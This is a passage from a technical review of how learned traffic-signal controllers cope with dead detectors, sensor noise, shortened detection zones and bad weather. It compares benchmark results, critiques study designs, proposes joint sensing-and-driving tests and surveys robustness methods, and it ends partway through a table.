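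The missing data increased delay more in the larger network. The controllers had trained only on the small network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the large network's size, which could let errors spread from junction to junction and add up, from the effect of its unfamiliarity. Shi and colleagues attribute the result partly to a change in the type of network.

Shi and colleagues were also concerned with the reports that vehicles send from their own sensors, which their controllers can use. These reports go missing when something blocks the GPS signal or a transmission is late. They cite earlier work in which a learned controller improved traffic even though it could detect only a small share of the vehicles, but those tests covered at most five junctions.

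### A benchmark with ten road networks

In September 2026, Al Rafi and colleagues released Sim2Signal, which covers far more conditions than the earlier studies. They trained controllers with exact data in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and then ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real street. Before adding any faults, they adjusted the simulated vehicles until average travel time under the same controller differed by at most about 19 seconds between the two simulators, so any much larger difference in the tests comes mainly from the fault.

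The road networks represent Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place has two networks, one with a single junction and one with 3 to 16. Al Rafi and colleagues built the Arizona networks from real signal plans and adapted the others from earlier research.

The benchmark includes two learned controllers, a DQN and PressLight, whose design borrows from max pressure. Each was trained separately on every network for 200 simulated hours, so unlike in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, no controller was tested on a road layout it hadn't been trained on. For comparison, the benchmark also includes max pressure, which receives the same faulty readings, and a fixed-time plan that gives every phase 30 seconds.

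Sixteen of the benchmark's 33 settings degrade sensing, with four levels each of random noise, shortened detection zones, dead detectors, and all three combined. Across ten networks and two learned controllers, this makes 320 one-hour runs with faulty data and no remedy applied.

The benchmark measures loss as the average travel time in SUMO with the fault minus the average travel time in CityFlow without it. For the DQN, the median loss was 69 seconds with dead detectors, 102 with noise and 322 with shortened zones. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore describe sensor failure as the mildest of the sensing problems and the shortened zone as the most severe. For PressLight, however, sensor failure was the most severe of the three, with a median loss of 90 seconds, compared with 61 for shortened zones and 57 for noise.

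These medians also depend on which severities the researchers included. The figure for dead detectors combines failure rates from 5 to 70 percent. The DQN's median loss was about 47 seconds at a failure rate of 5 percent, 48 at 20 percent, 333 at 50 percent and 606 at 70 percent. A ranking based only on the two highest rates would have put dead detectors near the top.

### Dead detectors on each network

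The most encouraging result comes from the single junction in Tempe. With a 50 percent chance that each detector had failed, vehicles took 155 seconds under the DQN, only 4 more than with working detectors. They took 198 seconds under the fixed-time plan and 401 under max pressure. At a failure rate of 70 percent, they took 370 seconds under the DQN, which was longer than under the fixed-time plan, and 504 under max pressure.

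Most of the other networks look quite different. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the DQN in SUMO, with the fixed-time plan in the last column. Each percentage is the chance that any given detector is dead for the whole hour.

| Network | No fault | 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% | Fixed-time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tempe, 1 junction | 151 | 154 | 154 | 155 | 370 | 198 |
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 82 | 86 | 90 | 324 | 421 | 133 |
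| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 127 | 168 | 168 | 2,499 | 2,499 | 183 |
| Bullhead City, 3 junctions | 145 | 177 | 458 | 543 | 1,862 | 194 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 55 | 103 | 103 | 102 | 93 | 114 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 71 | 144 | 82 | 82 | 797 | 169 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 junction | 36 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 158 | 54 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 83 | 102 | 109 | 750 | 850 | 107 |
| Hangzhou, 1 junction | 114 | 400 | 400 | 680 | 698 | 277 |
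| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 | 398 | 450 | 825 | 983 | 559 |

The DQN beat the fixed-time plan on nine of the ten networks at a failure rate of 5 percent, on seven at 20 percent, on four at 50 percent and on one at 70 percent. The two lowest rates are closest to those the freeway studies found in the field. At those rates, failures changed the DQN's travel time by a few seconds in Tempe but made it three and a half times as long at the single junction in Hangzhou.

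At the single junction in Bullhead City, traffic nearly stopped once the failure rate reached 50 percent, with only 53 vehicles getting through in the hour, compared with 1,348 at 20 percent. PressLight took 211 seconds there at 50 percent. It did worse elsewhere. On the three-junction network in Cologne, it took 448 seconds at the lowest failure rate, compared with 144 for the DQN.

Which detectors fail can matter more than how many. In Cologne's larger network, traffic moved faster under the DQN at failure rates of 20 and 50 percent than at 5 percent. PressLight showed the same pattern, with 448 seconds at 5 percent and 106 at 20 percent. The most likely reason is that the detectors randomly chosen to fail at 5 percent included one on an important lane.

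The table also contains some suspicious repetitions. At the single junctions in Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, both travel time and the number of vehicles served are identical at failure rates of 5 and 20 percent. The results for PressLight and max pressure repeat in the same way at these junctions. The draws probably picked the same detectors at both rates, since every run uses the same random seed. The benchmark therefore has only one distinct test of a modest failure rate at these four junctions.

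Max pressure generally coped worse with dead detectors than the learned controllers did. It beat the fixed-time plan on four networks at a failure rate of 5 percent and on three at 20 percent. In Cologne's larger network, its travel time rose to 1,257 seconds even at the lowest failure rate. Max pressure may do worse because it never chooses a phase whose lanes all falsely read zero over one with positive pressure, so vehicles in those lanes may wait indefinitely. A neural network has no such rule and may still choose a phase whose lanes appear empty. That is a disadvantage when the lanes really are empty, but it may have helped the DQN in Tempe.

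At a failure rate of 50 percent, however, the DQN was faster than max pressure on five networks and slower on the other five, so the Tempe result doesn't show that learning is safer than max pressure. In Bullhead City's larger network, the DQN took 543 seconds and max pressure took 240.

### Noise and short detection zones

Random noise could also bring traffic to a halt, but whether the DQN or PressLight did worse depended on the road network. At the single junction in Bullhead City, travel time under the DQN rose from 127 seconds without faults to 369 at the lowest noise level and 1,107 at the next. Under PressLight, it never exceeded 146 seconds, even at the highest level. On the city's three-junction network, travel time under PressLight rose from 147 to 2,208 seconds at the lowest noise level, while under the DQN it was 246.

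The same noise had little effect at Cologne's single junction, where the highest level raised the DQN's travel time only from 55 to 63 seconds. If the noise is measured in vehicles per lane, as seems likely, that level removed most of the useful information from the readings, yet the controller still easily beat the fixed-time plan's 114 seconds. This suggests that the plan, which gives busy and quiet phases the same 30 seconds, was a weak baseline at that junction.

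The tests with shortened detection zones gave the clearest evidence that a trained network can fail even when its data would support a good decision. With a 100-metre zone at the single junction in Bullhead City, travel time was 2,333 seconds under the DQN, 123 under max pressure and 131 under PressLight. The other two controllers ran the junction well with the same limited data, so the fault lay in how the DQN responded to it.

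A likely reason is that the DQN had trained on counts from longer stretches of road. A dead detector changes one input, but a short detection zone can lower the counts for every lane at once, producing combinations that were rare or absent in training. Max pressure only compares queues, so a limit that shortens all the measured queues may not change how it ranks the phases.

At the single junction in Tempe, travel time under max pressure was 149 seconds with every zone from 100 metres down to 10. Under the DQN it was 179 seconds with the longest zone and 900 with the shortest. The single junction in Ingolstadt had almost no queues to miss, and the DQN's travel time there stayed between 36 and 38 seconds. On Hangzhou's 16 junctions, shrinking the zone from 100 to 10 metres raised travel time from 394 to 780 seconds under max pressure and from 951 to 1,558 under the DQN, so there the missing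 information itself made travel slower.

The next table shows the number of networks, out of ten, on which each controller was faster than the fixed-time plan. Times that are equal to the nearest second don't count as faster. The mildest and harshest combinations of all three faults are the settings C1 and C4 described earlier.

| Fault | DQN | PressLight | Max pressure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest noise level | 7 | 7 | 9 |
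| Highest noise level | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Zone of 100 metres | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Zone of 10 metres | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5% dead detectors | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% dead detectors | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 50% dead detectors | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% dead detectors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildest combination | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Harshest combination | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Max pressure did best with noise and short detection zones, and worst when detectors failed. An engineer choosing a controller would therefore need to know which of these faults are more likely at the site.

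Combined faults sometimes did less harm than a single fault. At the single junction in Tempe, max pressure took 273 seconds with 5 percent of detectors dead, but 158 seconds in the mildest combination, which adds noise and a shorter zone to the same failure rate. In Bullhead City the time fell from 256 to 143 seconds. Noise may have helped by occasionally making a phase with dead detectors look busy, or other phases look empty, so that its waiting vehicles got a green. Different detectors may also have failed in the two tests.

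### How much weight single runs can bear

Every result for a controller tested without a remedy comes from a single run of one trained controller, always with the same random seed. Rerunning a released controller in SUMO gives exactly the same number, so the result is easy to check, but this does not show how much it would change with a different seed or another round of training.

The ten repetitions in the 2019 study give an idea of how large that variation can be. When long outages blanked whole phases, the standard deviation was 31 seconds with dropout and 53 without. Differences of that size between two single runs in the benchmark could easily be chance. The collapse in Bullhead City is harder to attribute to chance, because the DQN took more than 2,300 seconds with all four zone lengths. But all four runs used the same trained network, and a DQN retrained from scratch might not have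 the same weakness.

For controllers with a remedy, Al Rafi and colleagues averaged the five versions that did best in the deployment simulator. A city couldn't choose this way without trying many versions in live traffic, so the averages make the remedies look better than they would in practice. This doesn't affect the results without a remedy, which come from one version per network, chosen because it performed similarly in both simulators when nothing was wrong.

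The simulator also affects the results. At the single junction in Hangzhou, the fixed-time plan gave a time of about 552 seconds in CityFlow and 277 in SUMO, although it uses no detectors and the traffic was supposed to be the same. The researchers attribute such differences to how the two simulators handle congestion, and they calibrated only the learned controllers. The comparisons above use SUMO times for every controller, but a third simulator might shift the fixed-time plan's result up or down again.

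Travel time also becomes less informative once traffic has stopped. No vehicle can record a trip longer than 3,600 seconds in a one-hour run, so the averages of around 2,000 seconds or more all indicate a failed junction, and the differences between them mean little. The benchmark's queue lengths can't replace travel time, because they appear to come from the corrupted readings. On Hangzhou's 16 junctions, the DQN's average queue at a 70 percent failure rate is listed as 2 vehicles, although trips took almost three times as long as without faults.

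### Where the studies agree and differ

The 2019 study and the benchmark can be roughly compared at similar failure rates. When short bursts of failure hit single lanes and detectors were down about 17 percent of the time, travel times under Rodrigues and Azevedo's learned controller were 10 percent worse with dropout and 56 percent worse without it. At a 20 percent failure rate in the benchmark, the DQN did 2 to 251 percent worse in SUMO than with working detectors, with a median loss of about 29 percent.

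Several differences could explain why the benchmark's worst cases are so much worse. Its controllers had never trained with faults, and its detectors stayed dead for the entire hour. The 2019 controller also had simpler inputs, with one queue length per phase and the signal's own record of waiting times. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, state that a controller becomes more sensitive to sensor failures as its inputs become more complex. The results fit that view, but no study here changed only the inputs.

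In the benchmark, failures did not consistently do more harm on larger networks. At a failure rate of 20 percent, the DQN lost more performance on the larger network in three of the five places, and at 50 percent it did so in only two. Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that losses are more closely related to congestion than to network size, though they rank congestion by travel time, which also depends on how long the roads are. Their controllers were tested on the same networks they were trained on, so much of the loss that Shi and colleagues measured on 30 junctions may be due to the network being unfamiliar rather than large.

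The evidence on training with faults is less settled than the 2019 results suggest. Rodrigues and Azevedo concluded that controllers need to experience disruptions in training to become robust to them. Both also co-wrote the 2025 study, which simulated blocked lanes and drivers who change their route. In that study, training with such incidents did not improve a controller's performance during later ones unless it received explicit information about the incident. Blocked lanes differ from failed detectors because they change the traffic itself. Still, training that helped at one junction with one kind of failure may not help across a network.

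None of these studies tested actuated control with broken detectors. In the 2019 study it had perfect data, and the benchmark doesn't include it. Many cities already use actuated control, which also depends on detectors. The studies therefore don't show whether replacing it with a learned controller would make a city's signals more or less vulnerable to the same faults.

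## How bad weather has been simulated, and what those tests leave out

A snowstorm can hide a waiting car from a camera, and it also slows the car's start when the light turns green. Both effects lengthen queues, but researchers have mostly simulated them separately. In some tests the sensor readings get worse while vehicles drive as if the road were dry, and in others vehicles drive more cautiously while the detectors report them exactly. In one study, researchers fed computer-generated images of rain and darkness to a vehicle detector, but the traffic in those images moves as it does in sunshine.

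### A formula that hides vehicles

Toth, Ambroladze and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in Noisy Nonstationary IoT Environments*, a study from Stockholm University, simulate a junction of two roads. They reduce bad weather to one formula, the probability that the detectors register any given vehicle:

p = 0.8 × (1 − 0.005 × (N − 1))

N is the true number of vehicles on two opposite approaches, such as north and south. The second factor lowers the detection probability p as traffic gets denser. The 0.8 represents bad weather and becomes 1 in clear conditions. With 20 vehicles, p is 0.8 × 0.905 = 0.724, so the detectors count about 14.5 vehicles on average, compared with 18.1 in clear weather.

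Buses and trucks also hide other vehicles. Each one hides zero, one, two or three, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, for an average of 0.75. Two heavy vehicles therefore remove another 1.5 vehicles from the count on average.

| True vehicles | Counted in clear weather | Counted in bad weather | Bad weather and two heavy vehicles |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 13.0 |
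| 40 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 24.3 |

Toth and colleagues justify modelling an imperfect detector by citing a lidar system that averaged 64.5 percent detection accuracy on a standard test set. They give no measurement to support the weather factor of 0.8.

The formula only removes vehicles, so it can't simulate false detections. In the Illinois field test, daytime snow made cameras place several times as many calls as there were vehicles. A controller that handles missing vehicles well may still give green to an empty lane because a camera detects tyre tracks in the snow as a vehicle.

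The formula worsens detection in both directions at once, as a real storm would, but it applies the same factor to both, so it rarely changes which direction looks busier. Suppose 20 vehicles are waiting north–south and 15 east–west, none of them heavy vehicles. In bad weather the detectors report 14.5 and 11.2 on average, so north–south still looks busier. Random misses reverse the order in about 7 percent of readings, compared with less than 1 percent in clear weather.

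The simulation also appears to pick a new random set of cars to miss for every reading, so a car missed in one reading will probably show up in the next. In real fog, a distant car can stay hidden until the fog thins or the car moves closer.

### What the four Stockholm scenarios measured

Toth and colleagues used this model to test a controller based on active inference, which began as a theory of how brains perceive and act. The controller keeps a running estimate of the true state of traffic instead of relying only on the latest reading. For each direction, it assigns a probability to each of six congestion levels, from very low to jam. It updates these probabilities using each new reading and a table of how congestion usually develops. In the table, for example, a direction with medium congestion has a 70 percent chance of moving up one level while its light is red.

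The controller then scores both phases. One part of the score measures how close the predicted traffic comes to a preferred state with little congestion. The other part, which counts half as much, measures how much the next readings should reduce uncertainty about the true state. The phase with the better total gets the green. This process requires no training, although the researchers fitted the model to simulator data and set the table of changes by hand.

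They compared this controller with a DQN and a simple rule that favours the direction with more vehicles and gives a bonus to buses and the main road. The first scenario had no disturbances. The second added heavy vehicles that block the view, and the third also added bad weather. The fourth added an accident as well, in which an east–west vehicle near the junction stood still for 300 seconds. Each controller ran for one simulated hour with 100 random seeds per scenario. The table gives the average total time vehicles spent waiting, in seconds.

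| Scenario | Simple rule | DQN | Active inference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No disturbance | 14,172 | 7,132 | 7,300 |
| Blocked view | 14,400 | 8,385 | 7,341 |
| Blocked view and bad weather | 14,520 | 5,305 | 7,287 |
| Blocked view, bad weather and accident | 72,247 | 71,741 | 56,977 |

Vehicles waited 26 percent less under the DQN with a blocked view and bad weather than with no disturbance. Worse data can't explain this improvement. The researchers trained a DQN from scratch for each scenario, so the figures come from four different networks. They trained for 1,000 episodes in the first and third scenarios but only 500 in the second and fourth. The 100 seeds vary the traffic and the detection errors, but they don't show how much the result would change if the team trained the same DQN again. To isolate the effect of weather, a tester would have to run one trained network, unchanged, in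 every scenario.

The other two controllers did stay the same, and adding bad weather barely changed their waiting times, which rose by 0.8 percent under the simple rule and fell by 0.7 percent under active inference. Both changes are small enough to be chance. A likely reason is that the formula seldom changes which direction looks busier.

Active inference did clearly better than the others only in the fourth scenario, where vehicles waited 21 percent less than under the DQN. The accident in that scenario raised waiting times to between 5 and 14 times their level in the third. No scenario combined an accident with clear weather and an unblocked view, so active inference could have done better because it handled the accident better, not because it handled poor data better. The DQN used in this scenario had also received the shorter training.

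The controllers may have had better information than a real junction could provide. They received vehicle counts, bus counts and figures for the carbon dioxide emissions of the traffic in each direction, but Toth and colleagues describe detection errors only for the vehicle counts. If the emissions figures came straight from the simulator, they would have revealed some of the traffic that the weather was supposed to hide.

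### Slower drivers and perfect detectors

The rain and snow settings in the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues change how vehicles drive but do not affect the detectors. The values come from an earlier study that some of the same researchers worked on.

| | Normal | Rain | Snow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary braking (m/s²) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Emergency braking (m/s²) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
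| Time gap to the vehicle ahead (s) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Space between stopped vehicles (m) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Delay before pulling away (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The top speed is 13.39 metres per second, or about 48 km/h, in all three columns. A car takes 5 seconds to reach it from a standstill in normal conditions, 18 seconds in rain and 27 in snow. Compared with driving past at full speed, braking to a stop and accelerating again adds about 4 seconds in normal conditions, 11 in rain and 18 in snow, not counting time standing still.

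Travel time increased under the four altered driving settings, two of which simulate loaded vehicles rather than weather. As a group, these settings did less harm than delays in carrying out the controller's commands, but more than rules restricting which phase may follow another. The learned controllers had trained only with normal driving, so a green that was long enough to clear a queue in training may end too early under these settings, even though the controller has an exact count of the vehicles.

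But part of the added travel time is unavoidable. A car that stops three times would need about 40 seconds longer in snow even if the signals changed at the same moments. The benchmark compares travel times in snow and in normal conditions, so its loss figure combines the effects of slower driving and poorer signal decisions. The fixed-time plan helps separate the two because its decisions stay the same in any weather.

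The rain and snow settings also differ from the normal one in ways that have little to do with weather. They use a longer time gap, wider spacing and a slightly longer vehicle, and the same three changes appear in both settings for loaded vehicles. These changes cut the number of vehicles that can pass in a steady stream at full speed by about a third. Each queued car takes up only 4.8 metres in the normal setting. The 7.5 metres used for rain and snow is close to FHWA's figure for ordinary traffic, so some of the apparent effect of rain comes from replacing an unusually tight queue with a realistic one.

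Drivers in the simulation also keep the same top speed on snow as on a dry road, although real drivers would probably slow down. At that speed, a car needs about 60 metres to stop with the ordinary braking rate for snow, compared with less than 20 metres with the dry-road rate. It covers only 40 metres during a 3-second yellow, so a car on snow that is 50 metres away when the yellow starts can neither stop comfortably before the junction nor reach it before the red. Average travel time doesn't measure this danger. The benchmark counts near-collisions in its tests of different control objectives, but not in its rain and snow tests.

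Each setting in the benchmark changes only one part of the system, so none combines snow on the road with snow in front of a camera. Al Rafi and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

### Rendered rain, fog and darkness

A test can also simulate bad weather in the camera images and run a real vehicle detector on them, so that the errors come from the detector itself. *SynTraC* (Chen, Shirke and colleagues, 2024) did this with CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. The researchers placed four virtual cameras at a junction and collected more than 86,000 images in sunny, cloudy, rainy and foggy weather and at different times of day. Three widely used neural networks, none of them adapted to these scenes, then counted the vehicles. The table gives their average counting error, in vehicles.

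| Detector | Sunny day | Rainy day | Clear night | Foggy day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| RetinaNet | 0.66 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.13 |

The paper says that night affected the three detectors most, but its figures show that all three made larger errors in fog than at night. Rain had little effect on two of them.

Chen, Shirke and colleagues then connected two of the detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to controllers trained on exact counts. They used four learning methods, including a DQN and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Unlike the Stockholm team, they used the same trained controllers in every condition, so only the images changed. The next table shows average travel time in seconds with counts from Faster R-CNN.

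| Controller | Exact counts | Sunny day | Rainy day | Clear night | Rainy night |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 26.4 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 62.4 | 59.2 |
| Double DQN | 39.0 | 33.5 | 36.1 | 57.4 | 50.7 |
| Soft actor-critic | 24.9 | 47.0 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 29.6 | 31.1 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Fixed-time | – | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |

On a sunny day the DQN easily beat the fixed-time plan, but on a clear night it was 45 percent slower and let 55 vehicles through during the run, compared with 82 under the fixed-time plan. All eight combinations of detector and controller had longer travel times than the fixed-time plan that night. On the rainy night, two had shorter travel times, but even these let fewer vehicles through.

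With Faster R-CNN, travel time under the DQN more than doubled between the sunny day and the clear night, but the average counting error rose only from 0.64 to 0.74 vehicles. An increase that small doesn't predict such a large delay. Perhaps the night-time errors were mostly in the lanes that decided which phase got the green, but the paper doesn't examine this.

The runs lasted only 240 simulated seconds for each of three traffic patterns, and all used the same random seed. Some results are hard to explain as effects of weather. Under the DQN, for example, traffic moved slightly faster with counts from rainy images than with exact counts. When the researchers tilted the cameras upwards, so that the detectors found fewer vehicles, total waiting time under the DQN fell to less than half its level with exact counts. They explain that this DQN works better when the counts are lower, which suggests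 it had not learned to use correct counts well. The night results are consistent enough to show that darkness in these images disrupted control, but not to estimate how large the effect would be at another junction.

The published control results leave out fog, although it caused the largest counting errors, and snow is missing altogether. The fixed-time plan and the controllers with exact counts each gave identical results in all four conditions. This shows that the vehicles drove the same way throughout, so the weather changed only the images.

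### Controllers that read video directly

Newer designs use models that interpret both images and text. In *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one such model describes the view from each approach in words, and a language model uses these descriptions to choose between two ways of controlling the signal. In routine traffic, a controller trained by reinforcement learning sets the signal using traffic statistics instead of images. If the descriptions mention an ambulance or another critical event, several language models choose the next phase and check that the signal rules allow it.

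In simulations of junctions in South Korea, Hong Kong and France, the system cut waiting times for emergency vehicles by up to 65 percent compared with purely learned controllers. All of these tests used clear images, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator lacks varied weather and lighting. If darkness or snow kept the first model from recognizing an ambulance, the system would probably stay in its routine mode and not give the ambulance priority.

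*VLALight* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model both to interpret camera video and to choose the signal phase. At each decision, the model receives six frames from each of four cameras. It first estimates the number of moving and queued vehicles for each traffic movement and how these numbers are changing. It then combines the estimates with information from neighbouring junctions and selects a phase, either directly or after writing out a short comparison. A decision takes about 4 seconds on average, and most of that time is spent interpreting the video.

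Zhang and colleagues tested VLALight on seven traffic datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. On one New York network with 196 junctions, average travel time was 976 seconds under VLALight and 1,009 under the best competing controller, which received exact traffic data from the simulator. A controller can therefore work well from video when the images are clear. Models need special training to read even clear images, since a general-purpose model several times larger produced longer average queues than a fixed-time plan on all seven datasets.

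The study reports no tests with rain, fog or night images. The model is instructed not to treat a missing picture from a neighbouring junction as an empty road. In fog, however, a picture still arrives, and the road in it may look empty. Because the model also uses estimates from neighbouring junctions, one obscured camera could affect decisions at other junctions.

*Towards Intelligent Traffic Signaling in Dhaka City Based on Vehicle Detection* (2025) describes a street trial in which a camera-based system calculated signal timings for a junction in Dhaka and traffic police carried them out by hand. The trial ran into a lighting problem because the cameras were so low that headlights could easily dazzle them. It compared the calculated timings with the officers' usual practice, so it doesn't show how much the glare affected the calculated timings.

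### How to test sensing and driving together

Distorted sensor readings and a snowy road can each be harmless alone but cause a growing queue together. Suppose 25 cars arrive in a lane during ten signal decisions. The controller gives the lane seven greens when its readings are correct, but only five when snow distorts them. Each green releases up to six cars on a dry road and four on a snowy one. The lane can therefore release up to 42 cars with neither effect, 30 with distorted readings alone, 28 with a snowy road alone, and 20 with both, which is fewer than the 25 that arrive.

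| | Dry-road driving | Snow driving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct readings | 42 | 28 |
| Distorted readings | 30 | 20 |

The lane releases fewer than 25 cars only when both effects occur, and its queue then grows by five cars every ten decisions. Testing each effect separately would show no lasting queue.

A joint test therefore needs a single weather state that controls both the detectors and the vehicles. For the detectors, a simple model is

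z = D + F

where z is the reading for one lane, D is the number of real vehicles that the detector finds, and F is the number of false ones. Each real vehicle has a probability m of being missed, and F varies randomly around an average f. Both m and f depend on the weather, the time of day, the type of detector and the distance of the zone from the camera. Setting f to zero gives an error that can only undercount, as in the Stockholm study.

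Field tests can supply m and f, but the tester must first convert their published percentages. If 75 percent of all calls are false, for example, there are three false calls for every correct one. A rate over time is often easier to use. In the Illinois snow recordings, the system with the fewest extra calls at the stop line still placed about 1,500 more calls than there were vehicles over nine hours in three lanes, or nearly one extra call per lane per minute. If the controller uses queues or occupancy, the tester also needs to know how long each false call lasts.

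A simulation should apply the same weather to every exposed camera at once, because dense fog can blind them all together and independent errors almost never would. Visibility should also change gradually during the run, so that errors persist from one decision to the next and the controller has to recover when the fog lifts. Causes that affect only some cameras, such as a low sun, should be simulated separately.

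The simulator would then change acceleration, braking and following distance in the same run. It should also lower the top speed, which the existing rain and snow settings leave unchanged. These changes affect the detector's readings even if it works perfectly. With the spacing Al Rafi and colleagues use, a 50-metre detection zone holds ten queued cars in normal conditions but six in rain or snow.

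Bad weather may also change demand. Some people stay at home in a snowstorm, while some cyclists may drive when it rains. Fewer trips can hide a weakness in the controller. If only 20 cars arrived in the example above, the queue would stop growing even with both effects present. The tester should therefore simulate the storm once with unchanged demand, to isolate the controller's response, and again with demand measured on days with similar weather.

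To find out how much the combination matters, the tester needs four sets of runs with the same trained controller and the same random seeds: normal conditions, distorted readings only, altered driving only, and both. If T is the average travel time in each set, the extra harm from the combination is

T(both) − T(readings) − T(driving) + T(normal)

If the four times were 190, 110, 130 and 100 seconds, the combination would add 50 seconds beyond the sum of the separate effects. Running a fixed-time plan with both normal and altered driving would show how much the altered driving slows traffic when the signal timings stay the same.

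For a controller that reads video, rendered images replace the formula for z, and the rest of the design stays the same. The tester has to adjust vehicle movement separately, because making the images darker or rainier in *SynTraC* did not affect it. The images should also include drops on the lens, headlight reflections and partly snow-covered lanes, which caused many of the errors in field tests. Before testing the controller, the tester can run an ordinary vehicle detector on the rendered images and on real footage from similar weather. If the detector makes far fewer errors on the rendered images, the simulated weather is too mild.

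## Ways to make a controller tolerate bad inputs

Engineers can train a controller to handle bad readings, repair the readings before the controller uses them, or switch to simpler control until the detectors work again. Most research on learned controllers covers training and repair. Conventional signals routinely fall back on simpler control, but none of the studies below tests when a learned controller should do so.

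### Training with faulty detectors

If detectors fail during training, the controller can learn to work around them. When the reward is based on the true queues, never serving a lane with a dead detector lowers the reward further as the hidden queue grows. Over many runs, the controller learns to give such lanes some green time. Rodrigues and Azevedo used this approach successfully in 2019.

Domain randomization extends this idea to a range of faults. For each training run, Al Rafi and colleagues randomly choose a detection zone between 1 and 100 metres, a noise level σ between 1.5 and 5, and a failure probability between 10 and 30 percent per lane, and apply all three at once. They start with the controller already trained on exact data and train it for up to 300 more simulated hours.

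The weakness of this approach is that a zero can mean two things. Suppose a lane is truly empty 30 percent of the time, and its detector is dead with probability p. When the lane reads zero, the chance that the detector is dead is

P(dead | zero) = p / (p + 0.3 · (1 − p))

The chance is 45 percent with p = 0.2 and 15 percent with p = 0.05. A controller trained at the higher rate will therefore give green lights to apparently empty lanes too often on a street where few detectors are dead, and if all the detectors work, every one of those greens is wasted.

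Training with faults can also fail outright. Hu and colleagues trained several controllers with data missing from some lanes. Three of these controllers used one shared neural network for all junctions. When traffic was heavy and 40 percent of lanes had no data, none of the three settled on a usable decision rule on either road network tested.

Shi and colleagues train two networks only on complete data. One predicts the average future reward of each action, and the other predicts the whole range of possible rewards. The controller combines the two predictions, with weights of 60 and 40 percent. Their test on Manhattan's road network removed up to 60 percent of the vehicle data, but only speeds and exact positions went missing, and the controller always knew which lane each vehicle was in. Losing this data is a much milder fault than a dead detector. With 60 percent missing, even an ordinary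 graph-based controller had only about half the delay of fixed-time control.

### Estimating traffic at junctions without detectors

A program can also estimate the missing readings and pass the estimates to the controller. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this to road networks where some junctions have no detectors. The program estimates conditions at one of these junctions by averaging the previous readings from the junctions around it. A neural network estimates the reward from data collected at junctions with detectors, so that a controller can train at junctions without them.

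The tests used real traffic from Hangzhou and New York and artificial traffic on a grid of 16 junctions. Between 6.25 and 25 percent of the junctions were blind. The table gives average travel time in seconds for three ways of running the blind junctions.

| Network | Blind junctions | Fixed-time | Max pressure with estimates | Learned control with estimates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hangzhou | 6.25% | 337 | 334 | 330 |
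| Hangzhou | 25% | 396 | 383 | 331 |
| Artificial grid | 6.25% | 641 | 578 | 326 |
| Artificial grid | 25% | 574 | 720 | 540 |
| New York | 6.25% | 286 | 334 | 193 |
| New York | 25% | 1,013 | 1,219 | 317 |

The learned controllers in the last column did best, but some of the improvement may come from sharing one network across all junctions, including those with detectors, rather than from the estimates. In the other two columns, each junction with detectors has its own DQN.

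The fixed-time and max-pressure columns give a cleaner comparison, because only the control of the blind junctions changes. Max pressure with estimates was faster in seven of the 12 combinations of network and missing rate, and slower in five. Mei and colleagues conclude that it outperforms fixed-time control at the blind junctions on all three datasets, but their figures don't support this. One of the five slower results may be a misprint, since the New York figure at a 6.25 percent missing rate matches the Hangzhou figure to two decimals.

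Controllers trained only on estimates performed badly. In Hangzhou, with a quarter of the junctions blind, each blind junction had its own controller that learned only from estimated readings and rewards. Travel time reached 653 seconds, compared with 609 seconds under fixed-time control at every junction. A shared network avoids part of this problem because it also learns from correct data.

The estimates also depend on neighbouring junctions having detectors. When two junctions without detectors were next to each other, every method performed worse except the one that ran them on fixed-time plans. A failed data link that cuts off several neighbouring junctions would therefore also remove the data needed for the estimates.

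### Borrowing information from neighbours

In Hu and colleagues' *HALight*, each junction has its own network, and each message between neighbours consists of eight numbers whose meaning develops during training. The receiving controller weights its neighbours by their relevance:

α(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(n) / √d)

Here α(i, j) is the weight that junction i gives to neighbour j, and the sum runs over all its neighbours n. The vectors q(i) and k(j), each with d = 16 entries, are computed from the current inputs of junctions i and j, including the messages they have just received. If a junction has two neighbours with scores of 2 and 1 before the exponential, they receive weights of 73 and 27 percent.

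Each controller also has a memory, a set of numbers that it carries from one decision to the next. This can help even when a lane reads zero for the whole run, because the current phase is always a correct input and the controller can in principle track how long a phase has gone without green.

The researchers both trained and tested the system with missing lanes. Xiasha and Gudang are areas of Hangzhou with 9 and 16 signals. The table gives average travel times in seconds for heavy traffic.

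| Lanes without data | Xiasha | Gudang |
|---|---:|---:|
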